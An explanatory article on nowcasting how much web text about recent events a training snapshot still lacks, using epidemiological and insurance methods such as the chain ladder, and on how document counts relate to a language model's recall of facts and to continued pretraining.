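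It is often more sensible to count only documents written within, say, two years of an event, rather than all that will ever be written, and to estimate what share of those has appeared by a given time. The archive then only has to contain events at least two years old, and the result has a clear meaning. Lison, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number*, warn that with such a limit, researchers should drop cases with longer delays. Recording them at the maximum delay can bring back the truncation bias, because the data contain such cases only for older events.

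### Which dates to use

The event date is obvious for an earthquake, but not for a data breach that happened in January and that the company kept secret until June. Counting from January is legitimate, but it includes five months in which no outsider could write about the breach, so the disclosure date is more useful for estimating how fast coverage builds up. Either way, a developer has to use the same definition for the old events that supply the delay distribution and the new events whose missing coverage they want to correct for.

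People write about elections before they happen, but these methods generally assume that delays can't be negative. The simplest solution is to count only documents that report the result.

Dates are also imprecise. If an event happened on Monday and an article appeared on Tuesday, the true delay could be anywhere from a few minutes to almost two days. This is *interval censoring*, in which we know the period in which something happened but not the exact time. With dates d days apart, the true delay lies between d − 1 and d + 1 days, so we can approximate the likelihood by replacing f(d) with F(d + 1) − F(d − 1). Park and colleagues found that ignoring interval censoring generally made delays look more variable than they were.

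An error of a day hardly matters for court rulings that take years. Uncertainty matters more when we know only that a page appeared in the month after an actor's death. Charniga and colleagues advise against using the midpoint of such an interval. The midpoint here would give a delay of 15 days, but most of the coverage appears much sooner. Using F(30) − F(0) for that page, with time in days, lets the estimate place it near the start of the month.

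Pages that people edit are harder to date. An encyclopedia article about a minister might date from 2015 but include a sentence, added in 2026, about her resignation that year. The page's creation date would be 11 years before the resignation, and its last edit might only have corrected a spelling. We need the date when somebody added the sentence.

Overton, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England*, had the same difficulty with patient records. Health staff often entered a case first and added the date of the first symptoms later, so the case's reporting date was earlier than the date the symptom information arrived. Daily copies of the database would have solved the problem, but there were none, so they made the reporting dates later, using an average correction of two days.

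Wikipedia keeps every version of every article, so we can easily find when a sentence was added. On other sites, we can compare successive crawls of the same address. If a sentence is absent from the April crawl and present in the May crawl, we know only that somebody added it between the two, so the date is interval-censored.

An undated page must have been written no earlier than the event and no later than when the crawler fetched it. If the crawler fetched it on the snapshot date, the delay could be anything from zero to T − t. The page then contributes a factor of F(T − t) / F(T − t) = 1 to the likelihood, so including it has no effect.

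Leaving out undated pages biases the estimate unless they were written as promptly as dated ones. News sites usually date their articles, while reference pages often have no date, so a sample of dated pages probably makes text seem to arrive sooner than it does. The share of undated pages can also change over time. In the English mpox data, the share of cases with a recorded date of first symptoms fell from over 90% before June 2022 to around 50% by mid-July, after detailed questionnaires became optional. For this reason, Lison and colleagues warn against simply excluding cases with no symptom date. They estimate the missing dates together with the delays.

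The correction also requires the snapshot date, T. *Incubation Period and Serial Interval of Mpox in 2022 Global Outbreak* reports that earlier estimates from two studies could not be corrected for truncation because the studies did not give the last day of their data. A training set needs a separate T for each of its sources. For EngGPT2's European web text, T is April 2024. Anyone who used the model's release year, 2026, would mistake two years of missing articles for a loss of interest in the events of early 2024.

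## Predicting how much text a recent event will eventually have

Once we know how fast documents usually appear, we can predict how many a recent event will eventually have. Insurers make the same kind of prediction because they have to set money aside for accidents that have happened but that nobody has claimed for yet. Their standard method, the *chain ladder*, needs only multiplication and division, and many nowcasts epidemiologists use today build on it.

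### The chain ladder

The method starts from a *reporting triangle*, a table of counts by event date and delay. Suppose a developer groups a year's events into four quarterly cohorts and counts the documents about each. The invented figures below are cumulative, so cohort A's 150 documents include its first 100.

| Cohort | After one quarter | After two | After three | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
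| A (oldest) | 100 | 150 | 180 | 200 |
| B | 120 | 180 | 216 | not yet written |
| C | 80 | 120 | not yet written | not yet written |
| D (newest) | 110 | not yet written | not yet written | not yet written |

To fill the empty corner, we calculate how much the counts grow from one column to the next, using every cohort that has both figures. A, B and C together had 300 documents after one quarter and 450 after two, so the first growth factor is 450 / 300 = 1.5. A and B together grew from 330 to 396 in the third quarter, a factor of 1.2. Only A has reached the fourth quarter, when its count grew from 180 to 200, a factor of 1.11.

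We then multiply each cohort's latest count by the factors it still has ahead of it:

- B: 216 × 1.11 = 240
- C: 120 × 1.2 × 1.11 = 160
- D: 110 × 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.11 = 220

On the snapshot date, D has 110 documents and A has 200, but the chain ladder predicts that D will eventually have more.

Each growth factor equals 1 / (1 − h), where h is the reverse-time hazard for the same quarter. A third of the 450 documents that A, B and C had after two quarters appeared in the second quarter, so the growth factor is 1 / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5. The factors imply a completeness of 50% after one quarter, 75% after two and 90% after three, so dividing D's 110 by 0.5 also gives 220. The growth-factor method therefore has the same weaknesses as the hazard method. It misses documents that appear after the last column, and its last factor comes from the oldest cohort alone.

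D's prediction also depends heavily on a single count. Each document in its first quarter adds two to the predicted total, even if it is there by chance. And a cohort with no documents yet gets a prediction of zero, however much people later write about it.

### From a single number to a range

The chain ladder doesn't tell us how far off its prediction might be. To find out, statisticians treat each cell of the triangle as a random count. The average number of documents about cohort t that appear with delay d is

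λₜ × p_d

where λₜ is the cohort's expected eventual total and p_d is the share that appears with that delay. For D, λ is 220 and the shares are 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, so we expect 55, 33 and 22 documents in its three empty cells, or 110 in all.

If documents appeared independently, their counts would follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If we also knew λ and the shares exactly, D's total would have a 95% chance of falling between about 200 and 240. But documents come in clumps, since one court ruling can prompt fifty articles in a day. Many nowcasts therefore use the negative binomial distribution, whose variance is μ(1 + μ/φ) for a mean of μ. A smaller φ means more clumping. With φ at 10, D's range widens to roughly 175 to 265, and it widens further when we account for the uncertainty in our estimates of λ and the shares.

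Many models also smooth over time by assuming that the logarithm of λ follows a random walk, in which each cohort's value is the previous one plus a random step. If C seems to be heading for 160 documents and D's early count points to 220, smoothing puts D's estimate in between. This makes more sense for epidemics, where this week's patients infect next week's, than for news, where one celebrity's death does not cause another. Smoothing may still suit a steady category, such as all deaths of notable people in a month, because recent months are a good guide to the current one, but it would work badly for a month in which a war breaks out.

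To make the nowcast, a computer draws many plausible sets of values for λ, φ and the shares. For each set, it draws random counts for the empty cells and adds the number of documents that already exist. The spread of the totals gives the range.

### Models for filling the empty cells

The most common approach is Bayesian. It starts with a broad range of plausible values for each unknown and narrows that range with the data. Höhle and an der Heiden's model first estimates each period's total and then divides it among the delays. *A modelling approach for correcting reporting delays in disease surveillance data* (Bastos, Economou and colleagues, 2018) directly models the count for each combination of period and delay, which makes it easier to add other influences, such as region.

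Bastos and colleagues applied their model to severe respiratory illness in the Brazilian state of Paraná. By the end of week 14 of 2017, the database had 59 cases for week 13, below the epidemic threshold of about 65. The model already indicated that cases had probably reached the threshold, two weeks before the official count passed it. The final count was 71. The best version of the model they tested let reporting delays differ between health regions but used the same trend in cases for all of them. A model for text would probably need delays that differ by subject, since articles about football appear much faster than articles about tax law.

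McGough, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing*, combined a random walk for the totals with a single set of delay shares. They tested this model on 989 weeks of dengue in Puerto Rico and 170 weeks of flu-like illness in the United States, using only what the authorities knew at the time. Within the first week, the data included, on average, over 80% of flu cases but only about 4% of dengue cases.

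For dengue, the model had a relative error of 0.46, compared with 1.24 for Höhle and an der Heiden's method, in the weeks when both could make a prediction. The older method made no prediction in 45% of weeks, because the data had no cases for those weeks yet. For flu, the older method was slightly more accurate, with an error of 0.06 compared with the model's 0.07. McGough and colleagues ran the older method without its option for changing delays, which requires the user to specify in advance when the changes happen.

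When only 4% of cases appear in the first week, each early case stands for about 25 in the final total. The early dengue count rose by 16 or 17 cases in one week of August 1998 and another of August 2010, compared with a usual change of two or three. Both times, the model greatly overestimated the total, and its estimate came back down a week later. A nowcast of writing about a two-week-old law would be just as sensitive to a few unexpected articles.

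The modeller also has to choose how much history to use. A longer history gives steadier estimates but adapts more slowly when delays change. McGough and colleagues found that five weeks of dengue data was far too little, with a relative error of 7.4, but that anything from 12 to 104 weeks gave errors of 0.60 to 0.66. In *Nowcasting for Real-Time COVID-19 Tracking in New York City*, where the median delay was two days, two weeks of history worked better than three. Another way to handle changing delays is to let the delay distribution vary over time, as Günther, Bender and colleagues (2020) did in *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria*.

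*Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents a simpler method, baselinenowcast, which predicts with the chain ladder and sets the range from its own past errors. To measure those errors, it goes back to a series of earlier dates, makes a prediction using only the data reported by each date, and compares it with what was reported later. The errors at each age determine how wide the range should be for a count of that age today.

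Past errors have the advantage of reflecting everything that went wrong, including things nobody thought to put in a model. If predictions for cohorts as young as D have usually missed by 20%, D's range will reflect that. But a range based on past errors won't account for a kind of change that has never happened before. The method also needs a lot of history, by default three times the maximum delay, so a developer who counts documents for up to two years after each event would need six years of events.

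The third approach uses features of each event, whereas the chain ladder treats all events in a cohort alike. For example, a bridge collapse that leads to a criminal trial will probably attract late articles for longer than one that doesn't. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (Wilsens, Antonio and Claeskens, 2025) uses a machine-learning model to find such differences.

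Expectation-maximisation alternates between two steps. The first fills the empty cells with the counts the current model expects, and the second refits the model as if the table were complete. Without features, this gives the chain-ladder answer. If we start from the documents already in our triangle, the first pass raises D from 110 to about 150, and further passes bring it to 220. Wilsens and colleagues used decision trees or neural networks to do the refitting, with one model for the number of events and another for the delays.

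The models were trained on 133,157 COVID-19 cases in Argentina and tested on 171,384 later ones. The decision trees fitted the later cases best, with a loss 7% lower than an ordinary regression's. The neural network did worse than the regression. The models predicted slower reporting than occurred, because reporting had sped up since the training period.

A simulation by Wilsens and colleagues shows a more worrying error. One feature had no effect on the number of events but happened to be switched on for the last two days of data. The models attributed the low counts on those days to that feature, but the counts were low because most reports had not come in yet. The decision trees partly corrected the mistake, but the regression and the neural network did not. The same could easily happen with text. If a president took office a month before the snapshot, every event involving her is recent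 and has little text so far, and a model could learn that people don't write much about her.

### How accurate the predictions were

Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues (2023) ran the most realistic test, a preregistered study described in *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany*. From November 2021 to April 2022, eight teams submitted daily predictions before anyone knew the outcome. The data included 50% to 60% of the eventual hospitalisations on the day itself, and about 85% after two weeks. Nationally, most teams' predictions had about 80% less error than the uncorrected counts, and the best team's had about 90% less. For the most recent days, the average of all the predictions was the most accurate.

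The ranges were less successful because nearly all were too narrow. Most predictions were also slightly too low. Most teams had assumed a maximum delay of around 40 days, but more than 3% of hospitalisations were still missing after 70 days. The two teams with the most reliable ranges based them on past errors.

Johnson and colleagues later tested baselinenowcast on the same hospital data, with good results, but they counted only reports that arrived within 40 days. This excluded the late reports that most of the teams had underestimated. They also tested it on norovirus in England, where a more flexible regression model scored 35% better than baselinenowcast on a measure that penalises both misses and wide ranges, and a more elaborate Bayesian model scored 11% better. All three did far better than repeating the previous week's figures.

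The results from insurance are much less encouraging. *What Paid Triangles Identify about Reserve Uncertainty* (Van Oirbeek, 2026) applied the chain ladder and several related methods to 452 portfolios of American insurance claims from accidents between 1988 and 1997. In the median portfolio, the insurer ended up paying only 70% of what the chain ladder predicted it still had to pay. Payments were lower than predicted in 78% of portfolios, and in the middle 80% of portfolios they ranged from 9% to 126% of the prediction.

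For cohort D, the equivalent of the reserve is the 110 documents still to come. If only 70% of them appeared, D would end with 187 documents, fewer than A. An error as large as insurers typically made would therefore reverse the corrected ranking.

The table compares how often the ranges should have contained the final figure with how often they did.

| Data | Method | Stated | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
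| Dengue, Puerto Rico | McGough and colleagues | 95% | 87% |
| Flu-like illness, United States | McGough and colleagues | 95% | 100% |
| Flu-like illness, United States | Höhle and an der Heiden | 95% | 0% |
| COVID-19, Germany | baselinenowcast | 95% | 96% |
| Norovirus, England | baselinenowcast | 90% | 90% |
| Insurance claims | standard bootstrap | 95% | 51% |
| Insurance claims | best method tested | 95% | 69% |

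The ranges from the two insurance methods covered 92% and 93% of outcomes in simulations where the claims behaved as the chain ladder assumes, so the real claims must have behaved differently. With the standard bootstrap, which refits the model to many artificial versions of the data, 44% of real outcomes fell below the range and 5% above it. A wider range would have included more outcomes, but the predictions would still have been too high.

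Van Oirbeek suggests that something may have reduced claims across all the cohorts in the same calendar years. Simulating this produced the same one-sided misses, but nobody has yet shown that such a change caused the real misses. Many of the triangles were also nearly empty. Without the sparsest ones, coverage for the methods that allowed for errors in the fitted averages rose to between 61% and 71%, still far below 95%.

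I suspect the length of the delays explains much of the contrast with the German hospitals. When most reports arrive within weeks, a forecaster soon sees their errors and can adjust. Insurance payments take up to ten years, and by then the conditions behind the old growth factors may have changed. Coverage of celebrity deaths should behave more like the hospital data, and coverage of laws and trials more like the insurance claims.

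### Building the triangle for a training set

Using these methods on a training set is a proposal that would need testing. In a close parallel, *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents*, Xu, Sun and Zhao (2024) built a monthly triangle of data breaches from company announcements, news reports and other public notices. People reported only 5 of January 2022's breaches that month, but 91 by the end of the year. Xu and colleagues counted each breach once, when it became public, whereas a developer would have to count every document about an event.

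A developer can build the triangle from dated documents. The developer first needs a list of events from an outside source, such as an earthquake catalogue or a register of court cases, so that events with no documents yet still get a row. The developer then uses names, places and dates to find the documents that mention each event, and sorts them by delay. A single snapshot is enough if the dates are reliable.

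The other way is to compare successive crawls. In *Gaussian Process Nowcasting*, Hawryluk, Hoeltgebaum and colleagues (2021) built their triangle from successive releases of a Brazilian database of COVID-19 deaths, using the growth in each week's count from one release to the next. A developer could count the documents about January's events that first appear in the February crawl, the March crawl and so on. The developer wouldn't need to know when the documents were written, and the counts would include the collection delay, which is useful for predicting what a later training set would contain.

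A sensible target for the prediction is the number of documents about the event in a collection made two years later with the same crawler and filters. Estimating what a model would recall from those documents is a separate problem.

The chain ladder assumes that the delay shares are the same for every cohort. Changes in the crawler are probably the most serious threat to this assumption, because they affect all cohorts at once. In the latest quarter of our triangle, A gained 20 documents, B gained 36, C gained 40 and D gained its first 110. Suppose the crawler had reached twice as many sites that quarter and found twice as many new documents. The cumulative counts would then be 220, 252, 160 and 220, and the chain ladder would predict a final count of 575 for D. But D would end with only 440, even if the crawler kept reaching twice as many sites.

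Common Crawl's expansion in 2017 was a change of about this size. The simplest remedy is to count only documents from sites that the crawler covered throughout.

Filters don't distort the prediction if they always remove the same share of documents at a given delay, because we calculate the delay shares after filtering. A filter that favours pages with many incoming links can distort it, because new pages have had little time to attract links and are more likely to be removed. If it removed half of everything written in the latest quarter, D would have 55 documents and the chain ladder would predict 95 instead of 220. The developer could leave the latest quarter out of the triangle, but D would then have no documents, since all of them are from that quarter.

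**Steady growth of the web** does not invalidate the prediction. If the amount of text grows by a factor r each quarter, the expected count for cohort t at delay d is multiplied by r^(t+d), which equals r^t × r^d. The factor r^t becomes part of the cohort's total, and r^d becomes part of the delay shares. The prediction fails when the growth rate changes.

AI-written text has probably changed how quickly text about an event accumulates. Events from early 2022 could attract cheap generated articles only after several months, while recent events get them from the first day. Growth factors from the older events would be too high for the newer ones. A developer could make a separate triangle for text that a detector classifies as AI-written, although detectors make mistakes.

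**Deleted pages** can make counts negative. If 12 pages about an event appear between two crawls and 15 vanish, the cell contains −3, which neither a Poisson nor a negative binomial distribution allows. Hawryluk and colleagues point out the same problem with deaths that officials later attribute to another cause. Deletions also affected the German test. In January 2022, the state of Bremen removed some hospitalisations from its records, presumably because they were errors, and the nowcasts made just before then turned out much too high. Counting only first appearances avoids negative numbers and is the right choice if the developer trains on all the crawls together. A developer who trains only on the latest crawl should subtract the vanished pages, since the model won't be trained on them.

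**Copies** can inflate the early counts. If 30 newspapers reprint the same agency report about an event in D, they add 60 documents to its predicted total, even if the reprints lead to no further writing. The growth factors would account for this if every cohort had the same share of reprints, but large events probably have a higher share. Counting distinct texts is safer.

Most events have few documents. A count of three is compatible with an average of anything from about 0.6 to 8.8, so doubling it gives an unreliable estimate of the final count. A developer should therefore estimate the delay shares from many similar events together and apply them to each one, combining obituaries with other obituaries but not with court cases. Combining groups with different delays can make the estimates worse. When Johnson and colleagues used national delays for each age group, the score became 14% worse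 overall and more than twice as bad for children under five, whose cases arrived faster than the national average.

Because the delays are shared, the correction multiplies all events of the same age and category by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged. It can only affect how they compare with older events or events in other categories.

### Testing it on old crawls

A developer could check the proposal with a *backtest*, which makes the prediction using only earlier data and compares it with later data. *TiC-LM*'s monthly batches of web text, from May 2013 to July 2024, would be suitable. For example, the developer could set aside everything crawled after July 2020, predict how many documents each recent event will have two years after it happened, and check the predictions against the later batches. Allowing six years of history before each prediction and two years of outcomes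 after it leaves about three years of monthly tests, from mid-2019 to July 2022.

All the events need the same two-year limit. Otherwise the oldest predictions would look worst, because late documents about those events have had the most time to appear. *Example nowcast performance evaluation for model specification*, from epinowcast, applies a common limit for this reason. In the German test, most teams' scores worsened when Wolffram and colleagues compared the predictions with newer versions of the data.

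Later knowledge can also easily influence the choice of events. A list of December 2019 events compiled today would include the first cases of COVID-19, but hardly anybody would have listed them that month. The developer should use lists and filters that existed at the time, and fix the scoring rules before looking at the results, as Wolffram and colleagues did.

The corrected counts need to be more accurate than the uncorrected ones, and the 95% ranges should contain the outcome about 95% of the time. Since the purpose is to compare events fairly, the developer could also pair recent events with older ones and check how often the method correctly predicts which of the two will have more documents. A more complicated model is only worth using if it beats the plain chain ladder.

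The developer should report the results separately for each category and age. If the method works for deaths and elections but not for new laws, the developer could use it to correct the first two and wait for another crawl before judging the third. Even a good result would leave some doubt about whether the method works on today's web, because the newest events in the test happened months before the release of ChatGPT. Testing events that had AI-written coverage from the start would require more recent crawls.

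## From the number of documents to what the model can recall

Even a corrected document count isn't enough to determine whether a model can name the winner of an election. The documents have to change the model's weights enough for it to give the right answer later. An *exposure* is one occurrence of a fact in the training text, and *recall* is the probability that the model answers a question about the fact correctly from memory, without search. Recall does not rise in proportion to exposures. Halving the number of documents about an event may barely reduce recall if the event is famous, but can eliminate most of it if the event is smaller.

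### How recall rises with exposures

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked individual facts as a model learned them. They continued training partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model with 1 or 7 billion parameters, on passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart. Each exposure quickly raised the probability of the right words, but part of the gain then faded, fast at first and more slowly later. Gains add up only if the next exposure comes before the last gain has worn off. Chang and colleagues suggest this is why models learn rarely mentioned facts so poorly.

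If we plot recall against the number of exposures, with each step along the horizontal axis doubling that number, the curve is roughly S-shaped. It is flat on the left, because a few more or fewer exposures make no difference to a fact the model can't yet recall. It then climbs steeply and flattens again on the right, where the model already answers correctly nearly every time.

As an invented example, suppose that the chance of a correct answer after n exposures is n⁴ / (n⁴ + 250⁴), which is 50% at 250 exposures, and that each document states the fact once. As before, the collection holds 90% of an event's eventual documents if the event is two years old and 45% if it is three months old.

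| Eventual documents | Held at two years | Recall | Held at three months | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36 | under 0.1% | 18 | under 0.1% |
| 400 | 360 | 81% | 180 | 21% |
| 4,000 | 3,600 | over 99.9% | 1,800 | over 99.9% |

Halving the number of documents cuts the model's recall of the middle event by about three quarters. The largest event has more exposures than the model needs to learn it, and the smallest was too obscure for the model to learn at either age.

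Real curves can be even steeper. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies. Each biography had five facts, such as a birth date and an employer. When biographies made up 30% of the text or less, a model with 410 million parameters could complete almost none of the facts. At 40%, it completed about 80% of them. In another test, they trained the model on a random 56% of the biographies, and it learned 40% of the full set. When they included 62%, so that each biography appeared about a tenth less often, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

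Training for longer barely helped. With biographies at 20% of the text, a model with 70 million parameters still knew almost none of the facts after about 3,000 exposures to each. Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. Training reduces the model's prediction errors, and a small model makes fewer errors overall if its weights store common patterns of web text instead of rare facts. A fact's share of the training text therefore matters as well as the number of times it appears. If a developer doubles the training text without adding anything about a particular bridge collapse, the model could become less likely to recall the collapse.

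Other experiments found a gentler rise. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) planted fictional facts in the training text of models with 360 million parameters and tested the models with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose quickly up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) had found in *Physics of Language Models* that 1,000 exposures gave nearly perfect recall, provided the model was large enough to hold all the facts. The rise was probably sharper for Gu and colleagues partly because at least 1.6 million biographical facts competed for space in the models they trained. Partial knowledge also raises scores on multiple-choice questions, which smooths the curve.

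Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found a different kind of flat stretch. Their small model first learned general patterns, such as which universities are common, and then made no progress for a long time before it began to learn facts about individual people. During this plateau, the model was forming the internal connections that look up a fact from a name. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, as they do in real text. A large model probably gets past this stage early in training, so the plateau is unlikely to explain gaps in its knowledge of recent events.

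### Why the average loss looks small

In ordinary training text, recall rises much more slowly with the number of documents. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) used software to find names in 2.1 terabytes of training text. For each quiz question, they counted the documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were 10 such documents and over 55% when there were 10,000.

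That is 30 percentage points for a thousandfold increase, or about 3 points for each doubling. If the same rate holds for decreases, halving the number of documents means a drop of only about 3 points.

The counts overstate the exposures, because a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. When Kandpal and colleagues checked a sample of 300 documents by hand, only a third contained enough information to answer the question. They also tested whether the documents caused the model to answer correctly. For a sample of questions, they deleted all the relevant documents from C4, trained a new model with 4.8 billion parameters on the rest, and compared it with one trained on the full collection. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many documents and hardly changed on those with few. This is good evidence that documents matter, but deleting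 all of them is a much bigger change than halving them.

A newer study arrives at nearly the same figure from different data. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the works were real, correctly described and relevant. For 16 of the models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted this formula:

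quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀P + 0.46 log₁₀S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Halving S lowers the number in brackets by 0.46 × 0.30 = 0.14. The quality score then falls by at most about 0.035, and less near the top or bottom of the curve.

The small average loss and the sharp thresholds can both be right. If halving the number of documents lowers recall by 3 points on average, the model might be 3 points less likely to recall each of 100 facts, or it might lose three of them entirely and keep the rest. The experiments with biographies favor the second explanation. Facts differ in how many exposures they need, so average recall rises gradually with the number of documents even if recall of each fact rises sharply.

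The formula probably understates how much thin coverage reduces recall of a single event. The models chose which references to give, and presumably gave the ones they could recall best. Many works on a topic also add new facts instead of repeating old ones, so doubling the number of works doesn't double the exposures to any one fact. Size and topic together explain only 60% of the variation, so the formula is also a poor guide to any single answer.

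To estimate recall from a predicted number of documents, a developer would also need to know where the curve is steep for this model and this kind of fact.

### Larger models need fewer documents

The steep part of the curve moves left as models get larger. Gu and colleagues measured how often a biography had to appear before models of different sizes learned it. The required frequency was inversely proportional to the model's size raised to the power 1.15, so a model ten times as large could learn facts about 14 times as rare. By this rule, a model 1.8 times as large would make up for losing half the documents. The formula from Smith and colleagues gives only about 1.2 times, but it describes whole topics.

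Models with more parameters recall more obscure things. In the reference test, the version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters named real papers with a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the version with 405 billion.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) measured the effect of model size on a larger scale, with 1,400 factual questions in seven levels of obscurity. Many are about facts that a model can't work out by reasoning, such as the year somebody founded a museum. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, a tenfold increase in size raised scores by about 16 percentage points. The gain was 7 points for the easiest questions, 30 for the middle level and 2 for the hardest. These gains would fit a separate S-curve for each level, with small models already near the top of the curve for easy questions and even the largest still near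 the bottom for the hardest.

The pattern partly results from how Li selected and sorted the questions. Li assigned them to levels according to which of six increasingly capable models could answer them, and dropped the roughly 15% that a weaker model got right and a stronger one missed. Even so, the overall link with size is too strong to dismiss, and it changed little over time. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer ones did not score significantly higher than older ones of the same size, although smaller models became much better at reasoning over that period.

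Refusals complicate the comparison for commercial models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5% and Opus 4.8 only 61.9%, but the newer model declined to answer much more often, and the test counts "I don't know" as no better than a wrong answer. Li therefore treats the scores of cautious models as lower limits on what they know.

Most of these questions are about facts that have been on the web for years, so they don't directly measure recall of recent events. But if larger models need fewer exposures to learn a fact, a large model should recall more about the last months before the cutoff, which few documents cover, than a small model trained on the same text. The two models would then have different effective cutoffs despite sharing a training data cutoff.

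### When an old fact outweighs a new one

The S-curve describes a fact with no competing answer. In the earlier example of the minister who leaves office a month before the snapshot, 10,000 documents name her and 180 name her successor. Those 180 documents might be enough for the model to learn the successor's name, but it could still give the former minister's name when asked who the minister is.

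*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested this with a reform that changed thousands of facts at once. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished its 696 districts, and replaced 10,035 local units, which Phan and Nguyen call wards, with 3,321. Official tables show what became of every old ward, so the right answers are hard to dispute.

Researchers asked 67 models which province a ward belongs to, using three versions of the question: a plain one, one that began with "as of" and a month after the reform, and one that began by mentioning the 2025 reorganization. They counted a model as knowing the reform if, when the question mentioned the reorganization, it gave only the new province for at least half of the affected wards. At least 20 models passed.

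Of those 20 models, 14 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers to the plain question. In later tests of how dates affect the answers, 12 of 16 models gave only the old province 89% to 100% of the time when they had no date. Yet adding a date to the question brought six of the 20 models to 100% correct, so these six had learned about the change but still gave the old province when the question had no date.

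Hinting at a reorganization can lead models to guess. With that hint, three models that had failed the knowledge test went from no correct answers to between 19% and 43%, probably by naming a plausible neighbouring province. Giving the date reveals less, and with it the same three models got only 1% to 8% right. Correct answers after the date hint are therefore better evidence of hidden knowledge, though this hint also led two of the 20 models to say that some wards had changed province when they had not.

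The plain question may also have contributed to the outdated answers. It gave the ward's old address, including its abolished district, so a model could reasonably take it as a question about the old map. To check this, Phan and Nguyen asked about wards by their new names. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then gave the new province first in 85% to 93% of answers. But wording doesn't explain everything, because a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform.

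The old answer does not always win by so much. Phan and Nguyen cite work by Hossain and colleagues (2026) on changes of office holder between 2010 and 2024. In only 4% to 10% of the cases studied, four open models ranked the earlier holder above a later one whom they could still recall. Many of those successors had been in office for years before the models' training data ended, so far more had probably been written about them than about a minister one month into the job. Nobody has yet varied the number of old and new documents in this kind of test, and Phan and Nguyen had no access to the models' training data.

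Their results also fit the S-curve. Four of the models correctly named the new province for 68% to 84% of the affected wards, but the new ward for at most 4%. Newspapers everywhere reported the provincial mergers, but few documents would mention what happened to any one ward.

A test with only plain questions would date the end of these models' knowledge of Vietnamese geography too early. More text about the reform might not change that result much, since the models have already learned about it.

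### What developers can change

A developer who can't wait for more articles can increase exposures most simply by repeating the existing ones. If completeness is 45%, using each document about 2.2 times turns 180 exposures into 400. On the invented curve above, recall would rise from 21% to 87% if copies taught the model as much as new articles. This is a natural use for the delay estimates, but it would need testing.

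In the experiment with invented passages, identical copies at first raised the probability of the right answer more than paraphrases did, but the gain faded faster, and the two were about level by the end of the training run. Repetition can also entrench early mistakes. If the first reports of a bridge collapse give the wrong death toll, a model trained on more copies of them will learn the wrong number more firmly.

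Repetition is hardly practical for the minister, because matching the 10,000 old documents would take about 55 copies of each new one. Text that states when each minister held office would probably be more useful, since it would teach the model which fact is more recent.

Rewriting can make a fact more frequent while adding little text. Gu and colleagues condensed Wikipedia biographies into short entries with a name, birth date and occupation, and added these to the original text. When the entries totaled 30% of the originals' length, each fact appeared roughly three times as often, and the model learned about 20 times as many facts. A developer could write similar entries for recent events.

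They also got a fourfold gain by randomly discarding half the biographies, which let the rest appear often enough for the model to learn them. A developer could likewise concentrate on fewer recent events, but the model would then know nothing about the others. Increasing the whole subject's share of the text can fail. In one of their tests, when biographies reached 30% of the text, the model still recalled almost none of them, and its general abilities had already suffered more than they considered acceptable.

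### Continued training on newer text

Developers can also train a finished model further on newer text, which is called continued pretraining. The main worry is that new facts will overwrite old ones. When Zucchet and colleagues trained their small model on a new set of invented people, it lost much of what it knew about the original set within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new people. Mixing in old biographies helped it recover but didn't prevent the initial drop.

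A more realistic test found much less damage on average. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, trained six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on about 6 billion tokens of educational web pages, all crawled after each model's cutoff. They then tested the models on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions drawn from daily news. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose by 0.043 for events after the old cutoff and by 0.027 for events before it. Five of the six models improved on each set of questions.

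The likely explanation is that the new crawls contained many old pages. About 60% to 70% of the addresses had appeared in earlier crawls, so the models kept training on old facts while they learned new ones. A developer who trained only on articles about last month's events would lose this protection.

The averages don't show how many correct answers models lost. On true-or-false questions about events before the cutoff, OLMo2-7B, the model that gained most, changed 26% of its answers from wrong to right and 9% from right to wrong. Across all the training settings that Öncel and colleagues tried, models lost about 0.6 correct answers for each additional one they gained. Some of these changes are probably noise, because a model that guesses on a true-or-false question will often change its answer after any further training.

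Lucky guesses are less likely on the multiple-choice questions, and the results there look more like models losing old knowledge as they gain new. All six models gained 1 to 6 percentage points on events after the cutoff, while two of them lost 1 and 3 points on events before it.

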